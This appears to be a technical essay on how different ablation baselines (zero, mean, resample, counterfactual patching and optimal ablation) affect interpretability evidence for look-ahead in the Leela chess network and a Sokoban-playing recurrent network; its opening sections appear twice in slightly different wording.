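# Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation in studies of learned planning

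## What is replaced when a planning component is removed

Ablation tests what one part of a neural network does. A researcher runs the network on an input, replaces one of its activations (the numbers or vectors it computes along the way), lets the rest of the computation finish, and compares the output with that of an unmodified run. The technique is widely used in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain networks by their internal workings.

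Ablation matters especially in the study of learned planning because good play alone doesn't show whether a network looks ahead. Some networks play chess or the puzzle game Sokoban well without a search program. They might work out future moves internally, or they might use a very large stock of rules of thumb about the current position. So researchers look for a component that seems to represent a future move, ablate it, see play get worse, and conclude that the network was looking ahead. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) argued partly in this way. They set a single number inside the chess network Leela to zero and found that, in more than a tenth of their puzzles, the correct move's probability fell by the equivalent of a drop from 50% to 18% or lower. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural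 networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the work to longer lines of play and described zeroing components as "effectively removing their contribution to the model's output". *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) repeated the experiment on puzzles that the same network gets wrong.

Play got worse after someone replaced one of the network's values with zero. This doesn't show that the network needed the original value, because the zero itself could have done the damage.

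### Why something has to stand in

A trained network is a fixed sequence of arithmetic steps. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) describe intervening on a component as computing everything before it as usual, setting it to a chosen value, and then computing the later steps as usual, so that the change carries through to the output. The component's value has to be replaced rather than left out because later steps still need an input of the same size, such as the 768 numbers that a particular matrix multiplication takes.

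In transformers, the type of network behind most language models, each attention head (a unit that copies information from one position to another) adds its output to a running total. Skipping that addition is the same as adding zero, so even this apparent deletion replaces the head's output with a particular value. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) gives no reason to treat zero as a neutral state for a component.

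## What is replaced when a planning component is removed

Ablation is a way to find out what one part of a neural network does. A researcher runs the network on an input, overwrites one of the intermediate numbers or vectors it computes (an activation), lets the rest of the computation finish, and compares the output with that of an unmodified run. The technique is widely used in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain networks by their internal workings.

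Studies of learned planning rely heavily on ablation. Some networks play chess or the puzzle game Sokoban well without any search program attached. They might work out future moves internally, or they might rely on a very large number of rules of thumb about the current position, and good play is compatible with both. So researchers ablate a component that seems to represent a future move and, if play gets worse, conclude that the network was looking ahead. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) argued partly in this way in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. They set a single number inside the chess network Leela to zero, and in more than a tenth of their puzzles the correct move lost enough probability that a move starting at 50% would fall below 18%. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the work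 to longer lines of play and described zeroing components as "effectively removing their contribution to the model's output". Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, repeated the experiment on puzzles that the same network gets wrong.

Replacing a value in the network with zero removes the original value and introduces a zero. If play then gets worse, either change could be the cause, so the result alone doesn't show that the network needed the original value.

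### Why something has to stand in

A trained network is a fixed sequence of arithmetic steps. An intervention, as Li and Janson (2024) describe it in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, computes everything before the component as usual, sets the component to a chosen value, and then computes every later step from its inputs as usual. Steps that take the component as input now use the chosen value, and the change carries through to the output. Removing a component means replacing its value with another, because later steps still need a complete input. For example, a matrix multiplication that takes 768 numbers cannot run on fewer.

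In a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, each attention head (a unit that copies information from one position to another) adds its output to a running total. Removing a head by skipping this addition is the same as adding zero. Zero is an arbitrary value for a component, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out. If a head's output is normally close to some other value, training has fitted the later layers to that value, and zero may be far from anything they received in training. Leela also normalizes the running total after each addition, so dropping one term changes the scale of the terms that remain.

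The result also depends on exactly which vector the researcher overwrites. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compares two pieces of code that could both be described as "zero out head h". One zeroes the head's own output before a projection mixes all the heads, while the other zeroes part of the attention layer's output after that projection. On a controlled copying task, the effects measured for each head by the two methods were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

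### Leela and DRC(3,3)

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally combines a network with a tree search. The planning studies use only the policy network, which takes a board and returns a probability for every legal move in one pass. Without search, this network still reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. The version Jenner and colleagues studied is a transformer with 15 layers, 24 attention heads per layer and about 109 million parameters.

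Leela has one position for each of the board's 64 squares, whereas a language model has one for each token of text. Each square carries a vector of 768 numbers from layer to layer, and attention heads move information between squares in any direction. At the end, the score of a move depends only on the vectors at the squares where the piece starts and lands. This layout makes the network useful for studying planning because a researcher can pick out the activation on h4 after layer 10 and test what it contributes to a decision about g6.

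In Sokoban, the player moves boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player can push boxes but not pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) analyzed a recurrent convolutional network trained to play the game, called DRC(3,3) for Deep Repeating ConvLSTM. Before each move, an encoder processes the image of the board, and then three recurrent layers run in sequence three times. Each recurrent layer has a hidden state of 32 channels, and each channel is a grid with one number per board square. They found that in 59 of the 96 channels, high values mark where a box or the player will move later and in which direction. They call these path channels.

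Replacing an activation in Leela's policy network affects one decision, because the network carries no hidden state from one move to the next. DRC(3,3) does carry its hidden state forward, so a replaced activation can affect all the decisions that follow, and the researcher has to choose whether to overwrite the value once or at every step.

### Five replacements

A(x) is the activation that a component produces on input x, and M(x, a) is the network's output on x when that component's activation is set to a. The network's ordinary output is then M(x) = M(x, A(x)). D is a stated set of inputs, such as a collection of puzzles, and E is an average over D. L is a loss that measures how far one output is from another.

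| Replacement | Network after the replacement | What the researcher has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | M(x, 0) | Nothing further |
| Mean ablation | M(x, m), where m = E[A(X)] for X from D | A reference set D |
| Resample ablation | M(x, A(X′)), where X′ is a random draw from D, independent of x | A reference set D |
| Counterfactual patching | M(x, A(π(x))), where π(x) is an input matched to x except for a chosen difference | A rule π for building the match |
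| Optimal ablation | M(x, c), where c is the value of a that minimizes E[L(M(X, a), M(X))] for X from D | A reference set D and a loss L |

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits an activation into its average over the reference set and a deviation that depends on the input. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. Since the average is the same in every position, only the deviation can contain information about a particular future move. A chess study that zeroes a component therefore removes the average, which does not depend on the position on the board, along with the deviation.

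The mean may be a value that the component never produces on any input. If a component signals a mate on h4 in some puzzles and on b7 in others, the average is a weak signal for both squares. Resample ablation avoids this by using a value that the component produces on some input, called the donor. However, that value belongs to a specific, unrelated position, and results vary from draw to draw.

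For counterfactual patching, Jenner and colleagues made each donor board by slightly changing the original, such as by adding or removing a piece, in a way that altered Leela's preferred move. Optimal ablation, like mean ablation, uses one constant for all inputs, but it searches for the constant that reduces the model's performance least.

Three of the five formulas contain the reference distribution D, so mean ablation over tactical puzzles is a different intervention from mean ablation over ordinary games. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) lists the reference distribution among the choices that often go unstated, along with the replacement value and the metric.

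### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson start by asking how well a network could have done without the component. They separate two ways a replacement can hurt performance. Deletion is the damage from losing information about x that A(x) carried and later steps needed. Spoofing is the damage from false information that the replacement itself passes to later steps.

In one puzzle from Jenner and colleagues, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then moves from d4 to h4 and gives checkmate. Without the rook move, the knight move would only lose a knight. Suppose, as a simplification, that a single activation carries the fact "a rook on h4 mates" to the part of the network that scores the knight move.

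- **Deletion.** The later layers receive no information about the rook in either direction. The knight move now has only the rest of the board in its favour, and its probability falls. This is the fall that a planning study sets out to measure.
- **Spoofing as another input.** The replacement comes from a position where a black bishop guards h4, so that a rook landing there is simply lost. The later layers now receive positive evidence that the sacrifice fails. The network treats the puzzle as if it were the donor position and rejects the knight move firmly. Its later activations can look quite normal, since they would be normal for the donor.
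- **Spoofing by contradiction.** In the donor position White mates on h4 with a queen, and in this version of the puzzle White has no queen. The activations on the other squares still describe a board without one. No legal position yields this combination, so training never shaped how the later layers respond to it, and the probability may go to a move that is bad in both positions.

Li and Janson give a deliberately extreme example of how much spoofing can add to the loss. A classifier has two possible inputs and relies wholly on one component to tell them apart. Without that component's information, a classifier should assign half its probability to each label, for a loss of log 2. If the component's activation is instead replaced with the one from the other input, the classifier assigns all its probability to the wrong label, and the loss is infinite.

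A milder chess example can use the log odds of the correct move, the scale that the Leela studies use. Suppose two positions have different best moves, and in each position the network gives the right move 98% and the other position's best move 2%. The log odds of the right move are about 3.9. Pure deletion would leave the right move at 50%, with log odds of zero, a reduction of 3.9. Patching in the other position's activation leaves the right move at 2%, a reduction of 7.8. The component is important in this example, but half of the measured reduction comes from the false signal.

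All of the damage from zero ablation can come from removing a constant that later layers rely on. A component that produces the same nonzero vector on every input carries no information about the position, and mean, resample and optimal ablation all leave the network's output unchanged. Zero ablation can still ruin the network's play, because the later layers were trained with that vector present.

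### Off-distribution states

Almost every intervention on a network's internal activations, including ablation, puts the network into an off-distribution state, a combination of activations unlike any that normal inputs produce. Researchers often express their worry about ablation in these terms. Li and Janson observe that activations within a network nearly determine one another, and that one neuron's value can usually be recovered from the others in its layer. Changing any one activation therefore almost certainly creates a new combination. Someone who studies input features, such as the pixels of an image, can reduce the problem by drawing a replacement that fits the remaining features. Inside a network, this method mostly returns the original activation, because few other values fit.

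Checking for an off-distribution state is a poor test for spoofing. A new combination does no harm if the later layers respond to the replacement just as they would have responded to the original. A network can also be spoofed without leaving its normal range. This can happen with the bishop that guards h4. If the component is the later layers' only source of that information, their state may be one that a legal position produces.

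Switching components off at random during training (dropout) can make zero a fair baseline, because the later layers learn to treat zero as the absence of information. Li and Janson see two drawbacks. Retraining produces a different network from the one under study, and it favors networks that spread the same work over many components, which makes any one function harder to locate. For a network that already exists, like Leela, fairness has to come from the choice of baseline.

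### Total and partial ablation

An ablation is total if the replacement is statistically independent of the input, as in zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation. It is partial if the replacement still depends on the input, and the main example is counterfactual patching. In chess, the corrupted board matches the original on nearly every square, so the patched activation keeps most of the component's information about the position, and the measured damage reflects only what the corruption changed.

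Partial ablation is often intentional. A donor that matches the original almost everywhere introduces few contradictions, which Li and Janson regard as the main reason for the method's popularity. But it also supports a narrower conclusion. If patching a square has no effect, the square did not carry the difference between the two boards in a form the output needed, though it may have carried a lot of information that the boards share.

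A method's name does not determine its type. In one of their tests on DRC(3,3), Taufeeque and colleagues set the stored value of certain channels to zero and then let the network recompute those channels from the current view of the board. This ablation is partial because what reaches the later layers still depends on the level. It removes the memory of earlier steps. A mean can also carry information about the input. Li and Janson averaged activations separately for each word position in prompts of different lengths, and at the last position of the longest prompt the "average" would have come from that prompt alone. They pooled the late positions to avoid this. A chess researcher who computed a separate mean for each type of puzzle would have the same problem, because the replacement would reveal the type.

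Total ablations all delete everything the component's activation carried about the input, so if two of them add different amounts of loss when applied to the same component, deletion cannot explain the difference. The expected loss added by a random replacement is the average of the losses added by the constants it might take, so it can never be less than the loss added by the best constant. If Δ is the expected loss that a total ablation adds, then Δ(optimal) ≤ Δ(any other). Li and Janson attribute all of the excess over Δ(optimal) to spoofing.

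"Optimal Ablation for Interpretability" does not claim that the best constant is free of spoofing, since any value a component can take may influence the later layers. A well-matched donor is not free of it either. In the paper's tests on circuits (small sets of connections that suffice for a task) in a language model, counterfactual patching did more damage than optimal ablation even though it removes no more information.

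### Two ways to misread the result

Damage from spoofing can be mistaken for evidence of planning. Planning studies are prone to this error because researchers select activations that are unusually strong in positions that seem to call for look-ahead. Such an activation is also far from zero and from its own average, so overwriting it greatly changes the input to later layers. Some of the resulting drop in performance may come from losing information about a future move, and some may be damage that any change of that size would have caused at that place in the network.

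The opposite error is to dismiss a component that does take part in planning because removing it barely affects performance. This can happen when the baseline supplies a usable default. Jenner and colleagues filtered their puzzles for difficulty, and in 83% of the remaining puzzles the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the player's first move, usually because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. The figure was 47% before filtering. If a component represents the opponent's reply, its mean activation over the filtered puzzles could amount to "the opponent takes the piece that just moved", which is right about five times in six. Mean ablation would then barely change the network's play, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the network does not use the opponent's reply.

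Optimal ablation is the most prone to this second error because it searches for the default that works best. A baseline that reduces spoofing can therefore make this error more likely. Other parts of the network can also hide the effect of removing a component by compensating for it within the same run (self-repair), and no choice of baseline rules that out.

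## Choosing the component, the test positions and the score

The baseline, or replacement value, is only one of the decisions in an ablation experiment, and most of the others come before it. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compares seven studies of language models and reports that no two used the same method. It lists six choices that define an ablation, including the replacement value. A planning study also needs test positions where looking ahead matters and a score that detects the damage caused by the ablation.

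### What the experiment asks

A component is necessary for a behavior if the behavior fails without it. To test this, a researcher runs the network on a normal position, ablates the component and checks whether the right move loses probability. A component is sufficient if the behavior survives when everything else is ablated. Researchers can also test sufficiency by running the network on a corrupted position, restoring only the component's original activation and checking whether the right move regains probability. Miller and colleagues explain that this second test is more lenient because the restored signal can pass through parts of the network outside the circuit under study.

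A component can be sufficient without being necessary, or the reverse. Suppose two heads both carry the information that a rook can mate on h4. Either one is enough, so removing just one changes nothing, and neither looks necessary. Conversely, a component that records where the pieces stand is necessary for almost every good move Leela makes, but that doesn't mean it does any planning.

Jenner and colleagues started from a normal run and damaged it, which tests whether a component is necessary. Necessity alone is weak evidence of planning, so they also tested whether a component carries one particular piece of the plan. This requires a removal that spares everything else. They cut a single link inside one attention head, from the square where the player's next move will land to the square where the current move lands. A modest effect from this kind of cut is stronger evidence of planning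 than a large effect from removing the whole head.

### Does the ablation determine the task?

Miller and colleagues argue that the best circuit for a set of inputs depends on how the rest of the model is ablated, because the ablation partly determines the task. One of their examples is a tiny transformer whose weights were compiled from a known program, so its workings are known. At each character in a string, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its attention heads uses a connection from the input only to get the characters' positions, which are the same in every string. Resample ablation therefore puts back the same information it removed, and the connection looks irrelevant, while zero ablation destroys the positions and makes the connection look essential.

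Earlier researchers defined the correct circuit for this model by zero ablation, then used it to grade three circuit-finding algorithms based on resampling. The algorithms did poorly. When Miller and colleagues redefined the correct circuit by resampling and made all three algorithms work on connections, each one recovered it perfectly.

Leela also has fixed information of this kind. The input for each square includes a code for the squares a piece could reach from it in one move. If some of that code survives in a middle layer, zeroing the square's activation removes both the code and any information about the puzzle, while replacing it with the same square's activation from another puzzle preserves the code.

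Readers raised objections under the online post about the paper, also called *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. One argued that the task, if clearly stated, should determine the ablation, so zero ablation is correct for learning what it takes to reproduce a behavior from scratch. The paper's side replied that they had meant the same thing. They conceded another objection, that the task also depends on the reference dataset. The post had matched zero ablation with the task of deciding to output a name and then which name, and mean ablation with the smaller task of deciding only which name. But a mean taken over general web text would also remove the decision to output a name.

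The argument can also be applied too broadly. The post describes a circuit that recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. Mean ablation can reduce accuracy to 33%, which is chance, while resample ablation reduces it to 0% because the donor activation pushes the model toward a different sport. It would be strange to treat these as two separate tasks. In Li and Janson's terms, the further drop from 33% to 0% is spoofing.

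Two ablation baselines may give different results because only one keeps the component's constant information, or because one adds false information. In either case, an effect that appears only under zero ablation is weak evidence that the component carries a plan.

### How much to remove

The units a researcher can ablate vary greatly in size. A single attention entry in Leela is one of about 1.5 million and sets how much one square draws from another in one head. A whole head has 4,096 such entries, and a square's activation after one layer has 768 numbers. In the Sokoban network, a researcher can remove one channel of the memory or all 96.

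Removing a larger component is more likely to cause general damage. A large component usually does several jobs, and losing any of them can hurt play. More of the later computation also receives altered input. For example, wiping DRC(3,3)'s whole memory removes any plan it had stored along with everything else, so bad play afterwards could come from either loss.

Cutting one link may have no effect if the network spreads a plan over many components or keeps a spare copy, so a small removal can miss the plan. Cruz lists distributed effects among those his methods could overlook. A sensible procedure is to start with the smallest unit in the hypothesis and enlarge it in stages, with a control at each stage.

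The ablated unit should also match the claim. The best-known language-model circuit completes sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". Its discoverers described it as a set of connections between heads, but tested it by ablating whole heads outside the circuit. The remaining network kept 87% of the normal gap between the scores of the right and wrong names. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead, the gap rose to nearly 150% of the full model's. Unit size can also affect tests of minimality, which check whether a circuit contains unnecessary parts. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* describes a circuit that fails such a test when its parts are large and passes when they are smaller, the opposite of what one would expect.

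### Positions that call for look-ahead

Many chess positions need no calculation, and ablating a look-ahead component there might do nothing. Jenner and colleagues therefore filtered a large collection of puzzles:

1. They started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess. Each has a single winning move and comes with its principal variation, the best line of play for both sides. They required at least three moves in this line, counting each player's turn as one move.
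2. They discarded a puzzle if a weak network, Little Demon 2, gave more than 10% probability to any of the player's moves in the line.
3. They discarded it if Leela gave less than 50% to any of those same moves.
4. They discarded it if the weak network gave less than 50% to the opponent's reply.

About 22,500 puzzles remained, or one in forty. Most of the others dropped out because the weak network could solve them. Leela has to solve each puzzle so that the researcher has a known line of play to look for inside the network. The opponent's reply has to be obvious because otherwise the player's next move would depend on what the opponent chose. Jenner and colleagues set the thresholds by looking at a few puzzles and did not tune them on the ablation results.

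Anyone repeating the work should check the thresholds in the code. Sandmann and colleagues say the same filter requires less than 5% from the weak network on the first move and more than 70% on the reply. Their version, run with the original network and the full game history, kept 23,601 puzzles.

The filter rules out any estimate of how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary play. Zeroing one attention entry had a large effect in just over a tenth of the filtered puzzles, which is roughly one in 400 of the original puzzles. The rate for the whole collection is unknown because nobody ran the test on the discarded puzzles. The collection also leaves out ordinary positions with several reasonable moves. Jenner and colleagues say they do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every state.

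The weak network's failure on a puzzle doesn't prove that the puzzle requires look-ahead. Little Demon 2 has 390,000 parameters, and Leela has about 280 times as many. Some of the puzzles may be solvable with rules of thumb that are too numerous or too subtle for the smaller network. The filter makes look-ahead more likely, but the rest of the evidence has to come from the ablation.

Sandmann and colleagues kept the difficulty conditions and selected 8,648 puzzles in which Leela ranks the right move first at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. The look-ahead components behaved much as they do in solved puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects. A component can evidently take part in finding a good move that the network doesn't play, which a study restricted to solved puzzles can't show.

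The mix of puzzles also affects which component looks important. Cruz sorted puzzles by where the moves land. In his notation, 112 means that the first two moves land on one square and the third on another. Head L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12) had the largest effect on the 112 puzzles and a weaker effect on other types. Puzzles of type 111, where all three moves land on one square, depended more on two heads in layer 11. No head stood out in types 122 and 123. Because the first two moves share a landing square in most of the filtered set, averaging over the whole set makes L12H12 look more important. A study should report results by puzzle type, or at least state the mix.

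### What to measure

The chess studies mostly use log-odds reduction. If the network gives the correct move probability p, the log odds are ln(p / (1 − p)), and the score is the value before the intervention minus the value after it. At 50% the odds are 1. A reduction of 1.5 multiplies them by e^(−1.5), or about 0.22, and odds of 0.22 correspond to a probability of 0.22 / 1.22, about 18%. The same reduction looks quite different from other starting points:

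| Probability before | Probability after a log-odds reduction of 1.5 |
|---|---|
| 99% | 96% |
| 90% | 67% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 10% | 2.4% |

In the first two rows, the network still plays the right move. Log-odds reduction can therefore detect an effect that changes no decision, so it is good for locating components but poor for showing that play depends on them. Sandmann and colleagues also counted changed decisions. Among puzzles where patching had shown look-ahead and the right move ranked first just before the final layer, cutting one attention entry meant that the right move no longer ranked first in 29.9% of cases.

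Starting probability also matters when comparing sets of puzzles. In one unsolved puzzle, the same cut lowered the probability of the right move from 5.8% to 1.0%, a reduction of 1.79 in log odds. A fall from 50% to 1% would be a reduction of 4.6. If losing the information leaves the right move at about 1% in both cases, the effect will look smaller in puzzles where the network gave that move a low probability to begin with.

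Sokoban researchers can instead measure the solve rate, the share of levels the network completes. This is the behavior they care about, but small errors accumulate over an episode, and one bad push can make a level unsolvable. If a level needs 40 correct steps in a row and ablating one component makes a fifth of the steps wrong, the chance of finishing is 0.8^40, or about 1 in 7,500. If ablating another makes half of them wrong, the chance is about 1 in a trillion. On 1,000 such levels, both ablations would probably give a solve rate of zero, although the second causes 2.5 times as many wrong steps. Researchers also can't tell from a solve rate of zero whether the network has lost its plan or broken down completely. To rank components like these, they need a score for single steps or a milder intervention that leaves some levels solved.

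Divergence from the original output measures changes across all moves. The usual measure is KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. It suits tests of sufficiency, which check whether the remaining part behaves like the whole network. But it doesn't distinguish better play from worse. If Leela gets a puzzle wrong, an ablation that made it choose the winning move would count as damage. Li and Janson score against the original predictions and mention correct labels as the common alternative. On puzzles chosen because Leela solves them, the two methods usually agree on whether an ablation does damage.

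An average of any of these scores can mislead. An average log-odds reduction of 0.5 might mean 0.5 in every puzzle, or 5 in a tenth of them and zero in the rest. The circuit that kept 87% of the normal gap between names did so only on average, and individual sentences fell well above and below that figure. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) searched for the inputs with the greatest KL divergence between the circuit's output and the full model's, and found that this circuit departed from the full model even on ordinary sentences from its own task. Jenner and colleagues plot their zero-ablation effects across the whole range of puzzles, which is more informative than a mean.

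### Controls

Removing any component of a given size does some damage, so a study also needs to remove comparable components that are not part of its hypothesis. If removing a random component of the same type and size, in the same layer, does as much harm, the result is not specific evidence of look-ahead. One random component might be unusually harmless, so it is better to test many and see where the target's effect ranks among theirs. The Sokoban network has 59 path channels and 37 others, so a fair comparison has to remove the same number from each group.

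A fair control should change the network's values by about as much as the ablation it is compared with, and matching the number of values ablated isn't always enough to ensure this. In 29.8% of puzzles, the attention entry that Jenner and colleagues zeroed was larger than every other entry in its head. Zeroing a random entry that was already close to zero would change very little. Jenner and colleagues also removed the other 4,095 entries together, which usually did less harm. When a larger control does less harm, that is strong evidence against a simple effect of size. A larger control that did more harm would be weak evidence either way, because its size could explain the harm.

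The other control ablates the same component in positions where the best move needs no look-ahead, such as taking an undefended queen. If play suffers just as much there, the component probably supports chess play in general. The puzzles that the weak network solved can supply these positions, though the researcher should match them to the hard ones on the probability Leela gives the best move before ablation. An effect confined to hard positions supports the planning claim, but an effect on easy ones doesn't refute it, because Leela may look ahead even when the position doesn't require it.

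## Replacing activations with zeros: attention in a chess network

Zero is a natural replacement only where later steps treat it as the absence of something, and many activations don't work that way. Suppose a number inside a network lies between 4 and 6 on every normal input, and its position in that range carries all its information about the input. A later unit subtracts 3 from the number, so it normally outputs a value between 1 and 3. Setting the number to zero is arbitrary and damaging here, because the unit then outputs −3, which it never does on a normal input.

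The case for using zero is much stronger for attention weights. At each square, an attention head adds up messages from all 64 squares, and the weights set how much each message counts. If a weight is zero, the sending square contributes nothing to the receiving square. Weights close to zero are also common in normal runs, because the 64 weights for a receiving square sum to one and a few large ones leave little for the rest. Zeroing a weight therefore mostly amounts to removing the connection between two squares, though the details depend on where in the calculation the researcher does it.

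### Zeroing a weight and masking a score

For each receiving square, the head computes a score s_j for every sending square j. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one: a_j = e^(s_j) / Σ e^(s_i). The head's output at the receiving square is o = Σ a_j v_j, where v_j is the message (the value vector) from square j.

To cut the link from square k, a researcher can set a_k to zero after the softmax. The other weights stay as they were, so the row now sums to 1 − a_k. Alternatively, the researcher can mask the link by setting s_k to minus infinity before the softmax. This also makes the weight zero, but the softmax then scales up the others so that they still sum to one. Setting the score itself to zero does something else again, as an invented row with three sending squares shows:

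| Intervention on the first square | Weights | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 1 |
| Weight set to zero after the softmax | 0, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Score masked before the softmax | 0, 0.75, 0.25 | 1 |
| Score set to zero, where the scores were 3.0, 2.3 and 1.2 | 0.07, 0.70, 0.23 | 1 |
| Score set to zero, where the scores were −1.0, −1.7 and −2.8 | 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | 1 |

The last two rows start from the same weights, because adding the same constant to every score in a row leaves the weights unchanged. But setting the first score to zero nearly cuts the link in one case and strengthens it in the other, so a score of zero has no fixed meaning. This is especially true in Leela, where a component called smolgen computes an extra term from the whole board and adds it to each score before the softmax.

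Zeroing the weight and masking the score both stop the message, but choosing between them is still a choice between a zero and an average baseline. Zeroing a_k gives the same output as leaving the weight alone and replacing the message v_k with zeros, while masking gives the same output as replacing v_k with the weighted average of the other messages in the row.

The choice between zeroing an attention weight and masking it matters when messages share a constant part. Sandmann and colleagues' breakdown of Leela's computation includes a bias in the value vectors that is the same for every square. Because the attention weights normally sum to one, this bias arrives in full. Zeroing a weight of 0.6 lets only 40% of the bias through, so it removes something besides information about the position. Masking preserves the bias but makes every other message 2.5 times as strong. The two methods nearly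 agree when the removed weight is small but can differ a lot when it is dominant.

Jenner and colleagues don't state whether they zeroed attention before or after the softmax. They describe zeroing "attention weights" to block the flow of information, which suggests after, but they also write the attention pattern as QᵀK, the usual notation for the scores before the softmax. Sandmann and colleagues, who repeated the experiment, write that they zero the "attention score" to stop information flowing, although a score of zero wouldn't stop it. The instructions for HumanCompatibleAI's *leela-interp*, the original paper's public code, list `run_single_head.py` as the script for the single-head results but don't describe the operation. Both teams probably zeroed the weights after the softmax, since that fits the stated purpose. It is also easy to do. *Visualise Heatmaps*, a guide to lczerolens,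 an independent software library for Leela networks, shows each layer's softmax output as a separate array of 24 × 64 × 64 numbers that can be overwritten. Anyone building on the size of the effects would still need to confirm the operation in the script.

### One entry in L12H12

Jenner and colleagues patched heads one at a time and found that L12H12 had the largest average effect. They then noticed that, in this head, the square where the current move lands often attended strongly to the square where the player's next move would land. In the knight-sacrifice puzzle, g6 attends to h4, the square from which the rook will give mate. If h4 holds information about that mate, the head would carry it to g6, which helps set the knight move's score.

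To test this, they zeroed the one entry from the third-move target square to the first-move target square. The log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. As a control, they zeroed the other 4,095 entries together, which lowered the log odds much less.

This result weakens the objection that the experiment merely broke the network. The head has 64 rows of weights, each summing to 1, for a total of 64. If the zeroing came after the softmax, zeroing the single entry removed at most 1 from that total, while the control removed at least 63. If any disturbance to the head ruined Leela's play, the control would have hurt play more than zeroing the single entry did.

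The control gives weaker evidence about why this entry matters. Most of the 4,095 other entries move information to squares that have little to do with the correct move, and only a few layers remain in which that information could move further. When the look-ahead entry is large, the control also removes little from the one row that feeds the first-move target. A closer comparison would zero a single other entry with a large weight. Sandmann and colleagues later did this, and their results favor the original claim.

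Jenner and colleagues sorted the puzzles by effect size separately for each ablation, so the published curves compare the two distributions of effects but do not show which ablation had the larger effect in a given puzzle. Sandmann and colleagues made that comparison on their own set of puzzles and found that in 61.6% of cases, zeroing the single entry had a larger effect than zeroing everything else.

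In about 17% of the original puzzles, some 3,800, the opponent's reply lands on a different square from the player's first move. Jenner and colleagues found that the ordering reverses in these puzzles, and zeroing the other 4,095 entries did more harm than zeroing the one. This control also did more harm than it had over the full set, while every other ablation they tried did less. They suggest that L12H12 may do a different job in these positions, and a less important one, since patching the whole head there also had a much smaller effect.

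One possible explanation was that the head sends information to the second-move target, the square of the opponent's reply, which is usually also the first-move target. The researchers tested this in puzzles where the two squares differ by cutting the link from the third-move target to the second-move target. The effect was smaller still, so the relevant square seems to be the first-move target.

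The pooled result therefore comes mainly from puzzles in which the opponent recaptures on the square where the player just moved. For the other puzzles, the control does not rule out general damage from the ablation, though given the control's size, it does not prove such damage either.

### Cutting the consequences of a future move

If L12H12 makes the result of a future move available for choosing the current one, another part of the network must compute that result. Jenner and colleagues looked for this computation in what they call piece-movement heads, whose attention follows the legal moves of one type of piece. A knight head, for instance, mostly connects squares a knight's move apart. They inspected attention patterns by eye and counted 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads among Leela's 360 heads, spread fairly evenly over the layers.

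Their hypothesis was that Leela uses these heads partly to find out what a piece would do after a future move. In the knight-sacrifice puzzle, the rook heads would work out what a rook on h4 attacks. The experiment to test this went as follows:

1. They took the puzzles whose principal variation continues beyond the third move, so that the move had consequences left to analyze.
2. They selected the heads that match the piece making the third move. For a rook move, these are the 29 rook heads.
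3. In those heads, they zeroed the entries that carry information out of the third-move target square.
4. They left alone the entry from that square to the square where the piece starts.

The exemption in the last step separates two questions. In the example, the link between h4 and d4 is part of how Leela could consider moving the rook to h4 at all. Cutting it might lower the score of the knight move because the rook move had vanished from the calculation. With the link in place, the network can still represent the rook move, but rook heads can't pass on what the rook would do from h4. (The example only illustrates the design. Its line ends with the third move, so the filter would exclude it.)

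The log odds of the correct move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Two controls had little effect. One cut information out of the same square in heads for the other types of piece, and the other used a random square. The large drop therefore depended on both the third-move target square and the matching heads. If the whole network depended on that square, the first control should have caused a comparable drop. If the matching heads were fragile, the random square should have.

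The random square is the weaker control because it will often be empty and far from the relevant pieces, with little information to send. A harder test would use a square that the same heads rely on just as heavily, such as another square the rook could reach. The experiment also can't separate information about future consequences from some information about the present. For example, h4 might send information through the same entries about which pieces currently attack or defend it. Jenner and colleagues accept that these heads probably serve many simpler purposes besides look-ahead.

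The piece-movement experiment zeroed far more numbers than the L12H12 experiment, so their respective results of 60% and 10% don't show that piece-movement heads matter six times as much. With one exempt square, cutting a rook's consequences zeroes 63 entries in each of 29 heads throughout the network, or 1,827 numbers. The L12H12 experiment zeroed one number in one layer. The puzzles also differed, since only the piece-movement experiment required a longer line.

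### Reading a middle layer means zeroing the rest

Planning research also uses zero ablation in a less obvious form, the logit lens. Researchers use it to see what a network would have answered had it stopped partway. They take the activations after a middle layer and feed them directly to the part of the network that produces the output.

Each transformer layer has an attention sublayer and a feed-forward sublayer, which processes each position separately. In most modern transformers, each sublayer adds its output to a running total. If h is the total after layer k, the final total is h plus the outputs of all later sublayers. Feeding h straight to the output layer therefore gives the same result as running the network with every later sublayer's output set to zero.

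Zero has no natural meaning here, since a sublayer's average output may be far from zero. A surprising answer from a middle layer could mean that the network computed something and later discarded it, or that the output stage received activations unlike those it was trained on.

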